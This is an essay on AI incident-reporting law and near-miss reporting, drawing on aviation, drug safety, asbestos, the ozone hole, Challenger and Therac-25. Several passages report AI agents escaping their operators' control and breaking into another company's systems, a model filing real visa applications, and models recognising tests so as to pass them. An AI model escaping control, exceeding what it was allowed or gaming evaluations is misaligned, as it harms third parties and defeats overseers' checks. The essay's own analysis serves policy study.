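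The incident is good evidence that SB 53's threshold can exclude something important. The legislature wrote in the bill that timely reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An attack by hundreds of escaped agents on another company is surely an emerging risk, but the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about it. This one case is enough to show that the definition doesn't cover everything the legislature wanted to know.

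But one counterexample isn't enough to show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many other events fall below it and how many of those matter. If developers have 20 such events a year, California officials could read about all of them in an afternoon. If they have 20,000, a wider definition might cause officials to miss the next case like Hugging Face. That case is widely known because it was serious, but the harmless events that the same definition excluded are unknown outside the companies. Officials could find out both numbers by asking developers to report every loss of control over three months, whatever the outcome, and then counting how many they would have wanted to hear about.

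The case also can't show that a mandatory report would have prevented anything. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so a report about the attack might not have reached the state any sooner than the news did. A report about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May would have had a better chance of helping. If that activity had been reportable within 15 days, California would have heard about it by mid-June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the activity would have looked serious enough to report, or whether an emergency office would have known what to do with the report.

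### What governments have done since July 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled SB 53, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. This is hard for outsiders to check because the reports are confidential, so the public record would be empty whether or not companies were filing them.

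The federal government has moved faster, though without a new law. On 29 September the White House announced an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to several layers of controls and audits. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents. The demand therefore seems to rest on political pressure, which may be enough for now with companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House.

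Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also published voluntary guidance in October. It introduces the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set. According to Hoefer, such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. It doesn't count if the main cause was an attacker who tricked the agent. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them.

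The table applies four definitions to some hard cases. None of these cases would clearly trigger SB 53 as enacted. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and a court or regulator might disagree.

| Case | SB 53 in July 2025 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A model files real visa applications by mistake | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
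| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | Yes | No | No | Probably, under the non-binding guidelines |
| The lender's scoring error | No | No | No | From December 2027, if it is unlawful discrimination and someone notices |

Of the four definitions, the federal one best covers strange behaviour by agents, but it leaves out theft by humans, which the agencies treat as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Only the EU's rules could cover the lender. If a legislature adopted the wording that best fits the events of 2026, it would be well prepared for more escaped agents but no better prepared for slow, scattered harm.

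The EU has the strongest legal powers and has used them cautiously. In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it disclosed further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these as the first test of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

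By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. If a fined company appeals, the EU's judges may have to decide whether a model that escapes from a test still counts as part of it.

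## Near misses and other evidence without harm

An AI agent that tidies up customers' databases might mistake a customer's main database for a spare copy and send the command to delete it. If the command fails because the agent's password expired that morning, nobody loses anything, so this is a near miss.

The following week, testers give the agent a fake database and a working password, and it deletes the main copy in 3 of 200 runs, which is a worrying test result. One tester then points out that the company will soon run 50,000 copies of the agent on the same instructions, so a single bad instruction could destroy thousands of firms' records within an hour. Her warning rests only on an argument, because as far as she knows, nothing like this has ever happened.

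SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports of events that have already hurt somebody, so a regulator who relied on those reports would not learn about the near misses and other evidence described in this section.

### How much each kind of evidence can tell

The near miss is good evidence that the agent can go wrong in ordinary use, because everything except the last step happened. According to the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), "chance, prevention, or mitigation" can avert the harm in a near miss. Here the agent was stopped by chance, because a password had expired, and next time the password may be valid. If a permission check had stopped the agent, the company would have learned that its check works.

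Near misses are also more common than harms, which makes changes easier to see. Suppose one near miss in 50 ends in harm, and a company has 100 near misses and two harms a year. The year after it fixes something, it has 50 near misses and one harm. The fall from two harms to one is very weak evidence that the fix worked, because the count would fall from one year to the next about 40 per cent of the time without any fix. A fall from 100 near misses to 50 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

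Near misses indicate the risk of harm only if the two have the same causes. A company could halve its near misses by stopping agents from sending emails to the wrong colleague and still be just as likely to lose a database.

Testers can get results before a product is released and can repeat an experiment until they understand it. But the conditions are artificial, and a tester who tries enough strange scenarios can probably make any model do something alarming. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests could also miss dangerous abilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

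Suppose that one in ten models of a certain kind is dangerous, that a dangerous model fails a safety test nine times in ten, and that a harmless one fails it one time in twenty. If a model passes, the chance that it's dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 60 per cent of the time and behave well enough to pass whenever they do. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent, but a failure still raises it to 44 per cent. A failed test can therefore be useful evidence of danger even when a pass does little to show that a model is safe.

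Nobody can calculate a rate for a harm that has never happened, but an argument about one can help people decide what to check. The tester's argument depends on three claims: that all the copies share the same instructions, that a bad instruction makes the agent delete things, and that nobody could stop 50,000 copies in time. The company could check the first claim today, the second with another 200 runs, and the third with a drill. If all three are true, the lack of a precedent isn't very reassuring. Arguments about what a much more capable AI would want are harder to break into claims that can be checked, so they deserve some confidence, but less.

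### Why people discount near misses

Most people see a near miss as a false alarm, according to *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. To them, somebody took precautions or worried, and then nothing happened.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses. The participants were students and NASA employees and contractors. Each participant rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Managers with near misses were rated about as highly as those whose missions succeeded, and both groups were rated significantly higher than managers whose missions failed.

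A second set of experiments looked at the choices people make after learning about near misses. All participants saw the same failure data, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In one version, students entered daily instructions for a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and received payoffs for their results. People who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

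They could have had a good reason, because a system that survives a danger has given some evidence that it's sturdy. But one survival is weak evidence. If engineers think it equally likely that a system fails in 2 per cent of dangerous situations or in 20 per cent, a single survival lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 45 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were revising their estimates in this way and concluded that this didn't account for their results. The near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

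Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and are more cautious if they see it as one that almost did. A company could accurately describe the database agent incident in its log as "no customer data was lost" or as "an expired password saved the customer's data", but it will probably do less about the incident if it writes the first.

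Hospitals have the same difficulty. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of a fall, an X-ray problem and a wrong dose in hospital, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings were the same in every version of the questionnaire, but the patient suffered little or no harm in one, suffered severe harm in another and died in a third.

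| Average rating (1 to 5) | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the staff were | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| How important it is to investigate | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

So people thought the harmless incidents were just as avoidable but less worth investigating. If the aim is to prevent the next death, the same events with the same causes should be equally worth investigating, whether or not anyone died. There is still some reason to favour the deaths, since a bereaved family is owed an explanation. The effect was modest, and even the harmless incidents scored above 4. It would matter most to a team with time for only a few investigations, because that team would investigate the deaths. People with expertise in patient safety also showed the bias, but less strongly.

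Some near misses are never recognised or reported, so nobody has the chance to discount them. In a survey of 349 hospital nurses, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that only 33 per cent correctly recognised a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. Nurses have professional training and a reporting system, so software engineers without either would be unlikely to do better.

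AI developers reviewing their own close calls are in much the same position as the participants who rated the mission managers, except that they also know the people involved and may have a release coming up. Nobody seems to have run these experiments on AI developers, so it is unknown how strong the effect would be. A company could easily test this by removing the ending from a report of a close call, sending that version to half of its reviewers and the full version to the rest, and comparing how serious the two groups thought the event was. The company's attitude to safety probably matters too, since *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* found that observers recognise near misses better where an organisation visibly values safety.

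### How aviation collects near misses

In 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain, and investigators learned that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain earlier. That airline had warned its own crews, but nobody had told the other airlines. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, explains that this led the industry and the government to agree on a national system for reporting near misses.

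The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think compromised safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which can't punish them. At least two analysts read each report and identify the hazard, according to the pilots' association AOPA. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports.

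The immunity is limited. Slides from NASA (2016) quote the federal regulation, under which the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot can still avoid a fine or a suspended licence by proving that they reported the event to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

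NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the system's total at over two million reports. The National Academies chapter, from the early 2000s, put it at almost 580,000. The system has therefore collected more than twice as many reports since then as in its first quarter century, but this increase does not show that flying became more dangerous.

The counts don't show how often each problem happens, because people choose whether to report. Suppose that each year pilots stray from their assigned altitude 10,000 times and fly while dangerously tired 50,000 times. They report one in five of the altitude cases, because they could lose their licences over them, but only one in 50 of the tiredness cases. The database will contain 2,000 reports about altitude and 1,000 about tiredness, although tiredness is five times as common. The immunity can cause some of this distortion, because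 it gives pilots a personal reason to report rule-breaking. Pilots also report for other reasons, as AOPA says that about 42 per cent of reports don't involve infractions.

The reports are still useful. NASA (2017) describes the reporting system as a way to detect safety issues, sometimes from weak signals, and to generate hypotheses, and says it is not a "Big Data" system. If one crew reports that an instruction nearly led them into a mountain, the other airlines need to know, however many other crews kept quiet.

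### What drug safety shows about voluntary reports

Drug regulators also depend heavily on doctors and patients who volunteer reports of suspected side effects. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the reactions researchers could find by other means. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises their results. Across 43 estimates, a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

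Multiplying the number of reports is not a reliable way to correct for this. At 94 per cent under-reporting, each report represents about 17 reactions, but at 82 per cent it represents about six, and at 98 per cent it represents 50. Multiplying by 17 could easily give a total that is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and half of the under-reporting estimates fell outside the range of 82 to 98 per cent.

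Even serious reactions often go unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. There were 674 cases in six years, and only 4 per cent were reported to the national monitoring programme. Doctors almost certainly noticed the reactions, but in most cases they treated the patient and didn't send the form, so even an obvious and severe event may go unrecorded.

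Publicity about a side effect, such as a warning or a news story, leads doctors and patients to report cases they would otherwise have let pass. Specialists call this stimulated reporting. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 heart problems a year and people report 6 per cent of them, or 60. If a television programme raises the share to 30 per cent, the regulator gets 300 reports, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. A rival drug that causes 2,000 heart problems a year but has had no publicity gets 120 reports and looks much safer. The extra reports make the record more complete, but they distort comparisons with earlier years and with other drugs.

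According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. We can't tell from the count alone how much of the rise came from extra harm, and the same is true of AI incident counts.

One way to address underreporting is to look for cases actively instead of relying on voluntary reports. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared voluntary reports about two eye medicines with a study that actively looked for adverse reactions. They calculated the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses for each source, and comparing the two rates gives an estimate of how many reactions the voluntary reports missed.

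### Which features carry over to AI

Researchers often recommend aviation's near-miss reporting as a model for AI, though only some of its features would transfer well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system to show how confidentiality can encourage people to report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that companies make near misses easy to report and treat the reports as data about the whole system instead of as users' anecdotes.

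A government could copy the separation of NASA from the FAA by having one body collect reports and another enforce the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to amend the EU's system along these lines, by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. Europe's aviation rules show that a legal duty to report is compatible with leniency. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that these rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and don't punish people for honest mistakes.

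Immunity is harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it is the body that suspends licences. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to worry about being sacked or breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company worries about lawsuits and, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, about becoming known for unsafe agents. A safety agency can't protect the company from customers' lawsuits, because only a legislature can do that.

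Anonymity may be the part of aviation reporting that is hardest to apply to AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If a report says that an agent with a new kind of memory got into a rival's servers in May, people in the industry will know whose agent it was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains plenty of reports. But if there were 40 near misses a year and ten categories, each would contain only four on average, and removing the narrative would also remove the details that often make a near miss useful.

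Aviation also has professionals who know what normal operation looks like and discuss it with each other. Most people who see an AI system misbehave are ordinary users, and there are more than a billion of them. They could submit an enormous number of reports, many of them mistaken. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that existing systems collect reports only from humans, and that AI agents could file reports too. It also warns that agents could write convincing false reports, which attackers might use to distract regulators from a real incident.

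Having few AI developers does make near misses easier to sample. Aviation needs volunteered reports because regulators can't observe every flight. But a regulator with legal powers could ask half a dozen AI companies for a random sample of their agents' logs, much as drug researchers look for reactions among patients who never complained. If investigators found 30 near misses in 100,000 agent runs, they could estimate a rate of 3 in 10,000, which they couldn't do from even millions of volunteered reports. The sample would miss very rare events, so a reporting channel would still be worth having. The logs contain customers' data, so investigators would need to protect privacy.

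Governments have started to pay attention to near misses, as the US guidance of October 2026 shows. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares jurisdictions, has a separate indicator for whether reporting rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

### Whether rules should wait for documented harm

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", though their report doesn't recommend a policy. AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

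Many people think governments should lean towards waiting. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only after people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

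The best argument for requiring documented harm is that speculation has no natural limit, and the requirement at least stops people from winning a debate by imagining something worse. If someone thinks there's a one-in-a-million chance that a technology will kill all eight billion of us, that is 8,000 expected deaths. At one in a thousand, it is eight million, and no one can tell from past cases which estimate is right. A legislature that accepts such figures could justify almost any rule, and the next person with a frightening story could use the same method to justify the opposite rule.

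Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that this demand favours whoever controls the data. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no law required one. Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from keeping honest records, as McGregor explained. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design's dangers in an email. If developers decide what to document, a shortage of documented harm may reflect their choices more than the amount of harm that occurred.

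They add that some effects are much easier to study than others. It's fairly simple to train a model not to insult a group of people, and to check that it no longer does, but models trained this way still show subtler prejudice in the associations they make. A government that acted only on solid evidence would deal with the insults first and perhaps never get to the associations. A clean record also can't rule out a failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it broke apart on its tenth.

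Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with statements from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates, and some are hard to tell apart. This is the weakest part of their case, because people ask for more evidence in the same words whether they are stalling or the evidence really is thin. The same goes for the complaint that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article wrong.

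Most usefully, they separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, from rules about how developers go about it, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt a reporting duty, because reports give a government the information it lacks. They list 15 rules of this second kind, including risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had a law on reporting AI incidents.

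Put this way, the two sides are closer than they sound. The article with seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", and it also called for incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to invented probabilities doesn't apply to a duty to report, because that duty can be justified without a probability of doom. The gap also narrowed in 2026, when agents broke into real companies. Loss of control over them is therefore no longer hypothetical, although no incident so far comes close to the mass casualties that SB 1047's supporters feared.

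Those who would rather wait still have a strong argument that reporting duties produce alarming documents, and that legislators may respond with strict rules the evidence doesn't justify. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This answer would be more convincing if the information were balanced. But they themselves argue that evidence about AI is biased, and a reporting law that covers only dramatic events would add another bias.

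A second difficulty is that Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to use developers' documents, so that companies have a reason to be careful, whereas aviation gets candid reports by promising not to use them for punishment. A government probably can't do both with the same document. It could require companies to keep logs and hand them over when something goes wrong, while protecting what engineers volunteer about close calls. European aviation combines its two kinds of report in roughly this way.

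An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A strict rule would cost 10 and would prevent 100 of harm if a certain danger is real. The chance of that is 5 per cent, so the rule would prevent only 5 of harm on average and isn't worth passing yet. A duty to report near misses costs 1. If the danger is real, the reports reveal it early enough to save 50, after subtracting the cost of the strict rule that follows. The average saving is 2.5, so the duty is worth having even though the strict rule isn't. If companies had to report only actual harm, the warning would come later and might save 15, or 0.75 on average, which is less than the duty costs.

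If the danger isn't real, near-miss reports might still frighten the legislature into passing the strict rule. In that case, the reporting duty does more harm than good if the chance of the rule passing is above about 16 per cent. A chance that high is plausible, because drug reports have surged after a television programme. The chance would be lower if officials also had a random sample of logs, because they could check whether near misses were really becoming more common before passing the rule.

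## Early warnings missed in earlier technologies

People who want governments to act early on AI often point to older dangers that somebody noticed long before anyone dealt with them. Asbestos, the ozone hole, the space shuttle Challenger and a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 are among the best documented. The filters that stopped the early signs of trouble were quite different in each case.

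### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. She listed asbestos work among four dusty trades whose danger was easy to demonstrate. A medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and saw sharp, jagged particles. Women inspectors made two similar reports in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the reports circulated widely among policymakers and politicians, who ignored them without refuting them.

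Officials had another chance in 1906, when a London doctor, Montague Murray, gave evidence to a government inquiry into industrial disease. He had treated a 33-year-old man who had worked in an asbestos factory for 14 years. The man said that of the ten people working in his room when he started, only he was still alive. Finding out whether the other nine had died would probably have taken a few days, but nobody checked. Murray added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

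In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but Britain's Factory Department still saw too little evidence for further action. It changed its position after a survey of 363 workers in 1928 and 1929. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 years in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, while nobody with less than four years had it. In 1931 Britain introduced rules on dust, 33 years after Deane's report. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them before 1969. Britain banned asbestos altogether in 1999, long after researchers had shown that it also causes cancer.

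Asbestos killed people slowly and one at a time, so there was never an accident to report. Workers who fell ill left the factory, so visitors met only those who were still well. Deane recognised this in 1898, when she wrote that the only convincing proof would be comparative statistics of deaths or health, which inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect. More than 50 years later, an asbestos company's doctor visited the Canadian mines and was reassured to find many workers over 70 "active and vigorous". The survey of 363 workers had the same flaw, because it left out everyone who had already quit through illness.

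Gee and Greenberg call a second trap the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and by then the factories have usually become less dusty. Their owners can say that the sick workers were exposed under the old conditions and that the new ones are safe, and nobody can prove them wrong for another few decades. Murray made this argument in 1906, and researchers made it again in 1964, when they suggested that one factory might have eliminated the danger completely.

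Money also mattered, particularly later on. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the company's directors tried to stop him publishing. According to The Independent, the 1969 safety limits rested on a single study by the manufacturer, and one of the men who did the study later called it "not adequate for the purpose".

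### The ozone hole

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. NASA had been measuring ozone from satellites for years, and the usual explanation for why it hadn't reported the thinning is that its software had discarded the low readings as errors. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, still says that NASA's scientists had instructed their computer to ignore anything outside the expected range.

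The story that NASA's software deleted low ozone readings over Antarctica is mostly wrong. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace it and got a reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team. Pukelsheim published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters said the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had ever reliably measured so little, but it never deleted data. He blamed the myth on a colleague who hadn't been working on the data at the time and gave a wrong answer on television.

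The flags in fact alerted NASA to the problem. Its data processing ran about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 readings only in the summer of 1984. When the number of flags jumped, the team compared the satellite's figures with those from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data it could get. The South Pole reported a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. But the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so their figure was worthless.

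NASA's scientists had good reason to doubt their satellite's readings. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that experts expected the ozone layer to thin by about 1 per cent a decade, and that the satellite was well past its one-year design life. The software also compared readings with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, the thinnest of which contained 200 units of ozone, so it couldn't reliably process anything much lower. Correct South Pole data arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite's readings. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference.

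A letter to NASA could have shortened the delay. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to ask whether NASA's satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. The team couldn't have answered at once, because it hadn't yet processed that month's data. But if someone had passed the letter on, the team would have known the following summer that readings from a second ground station contradicted those from the South Pole.

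Joe Farman, who led the British group, gave a different account in an interview, saying that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and nobody was looking at the flags. A reader quotes the interview below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Because Farman didn't work at NASA and the NASA scientists were defending their own record, the best evidence is the summary the scientists submitted in December 1984, which shows that they had noticed the low readings months before the British paper appeared.

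The 19-month delay between the October 1983 readings and their publication probably did little harm. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, thinks another group would soon have reported the ozone hole, with much the same effect on the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They suspected that cold made the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal quickly. A year earlier, on a launch with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had got past the main seal in two joints. The forecast for Challenger was 31°F. NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

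The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the evidence in 1989, and Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger*. The discussion that evening concerned the seven earlier flights with damaged O-rings. A chart of those flights seemed to show no effect of temperature because it was roughly U-shaped, with the most damage at the coldest launch and the next most at the warmest. The chart left out the flights without damage, which were thought to contribute no information, but the table includes them.

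| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

The seven flights with damage were four cold launches and three warm ones, which alone is little evidence that temperature mattered. Across all 23 flights, however, damage occurred on 100 per cent of the cold launches and 16 per cent of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

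That figure is a little unfair, because it depends on a dividing line that anyone can choose after seeing the data. Dalal and his colleagues used a statistical model without such a line and still found strong evidence that temperature had an effect. They estimated at least a 13 per cent chance that a joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. The 13 per cent is an extrapolation, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. But a day's delay is so minor compared with the loss of a crew that even a much smaller chance would have justified waiting.

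The design expert Edward Tufte later argued that a proper chart would have saved the astronauts, and blamed the engineers for not drawing one. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied in a paper with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) that they didn't have the temperatures for all the flights. The engineers had asked for data on the cause of the leaks and hadn't received it. They had also reached the right conclusion without the chart and told their managers. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this defence, but nobody disputes that the engineers first recommended against launching.

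The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch didn't know about the contractor Thiokol's initial recommendation against it, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent trouble with the O-rings. It also traced the problem back to early tests of the joint, whose implications Thiokol had not accepted. A better chart of the O-ring data might have made it harder for managers to overrule the engineers, but it wouldn't have helped those officials, because they didn't know about the dispute.

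### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died. Only 11 of the machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture on the paper.

The first overdose was in Georgia in June 1985 and the second in Ontario that July. After the Ontario case the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), modified the machines, including one in Yakima, Washington. In December a woman treated in Yakima developed striped reddening on her hip, and staff continued her treatment. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged a malfunction in Georgia or Yakima until people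 understood the later accidents.

Each hospital had one strange injury, which could have been bad luck. Suppose an injury like this occurs from some unrelated cause once in 20 years at any one hospital. A hospital would then have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one between June and December 1985, and one case among 11 hospitals wouldn't be very surprising. But the chance of three or more among the 11 hospitals in those seven months would be only about 1 in 230. AECL was best placed to connect the cases, and it also had the most to lose from doing so.

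Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected an entry very quickly. That was ten months after the overdose in Georgia. The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software error, so finding one fault hadn't made the machine safe. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software remains incomplete.

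### Unseen, disbelieved or unwelcome

| Case | First clear sign | Who had it | What stopped it | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Report of lung injuries, 1898 | A factory inspector | Nobody counted the deaths, and officials trusted that factories were getting cleaner | 33 years to the first rules, 101 to a ban | A survey of workers |
| Ozone hole | Very low readings, October 1983 | British scientists and, unprocessed, NASA | Slow processing, a faulty check and a misdirected letter | 19 months | The British paper |
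| Challenger | Gas leak on a cold launch, January 1985 | Thiokol's engineers | Managers overruled them, and the evidence left out undamaged flights | One year | The accident |
| Therac-25 | Overdose in Georgia, June 1985 | One hospital | Hospitals didn't share cases, and the manufacturer denied a fault | Ten months | A hospital physicist who reproduced the fault |

Officials could see the asbestos reports but didn't believe them strongly enough to check, and the industry later had reasons to hope they were wrong. NASA saw the low ozone readings and sensibly doubted them. Thiokol's engineers believed their evidence, but the managers who had to approve the launch didn't welcome it. Most hospitals using the Therac-25 never saw reports of the other cases, and the manufacturer didn't believe them. Ansoff's three filters fit these cases fairly well, but they don't explain a warning missed because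 a letter was misdirected.

A remedy for one case might therefore not have helped in another. More data would have settled the asbestos question and probably shortened the ozone delay. It would have helped less with Challenger, where the people who had the data lacked the authority to stop the launch.

The European Environment Agency looked for a wider pattern in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume had 14 case studies, including the asbestos chapter. Its editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. The 2013 volume added more cases, including lead in petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and the agency concluded that many of them held similar lessons. One lesson from asbestos is that authorities should follow up what victims, family doctors and factory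 inspectors tell them, because such people can be years ahead of the experts.

### What missed warnings can't tell us

All four signs were present, but only because a collection of missed warnings can't include a disaster that had no warning. The collection also leaves out all ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that all 14 cases in the 2001 volume were real dangers that authorities had neglected. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged.

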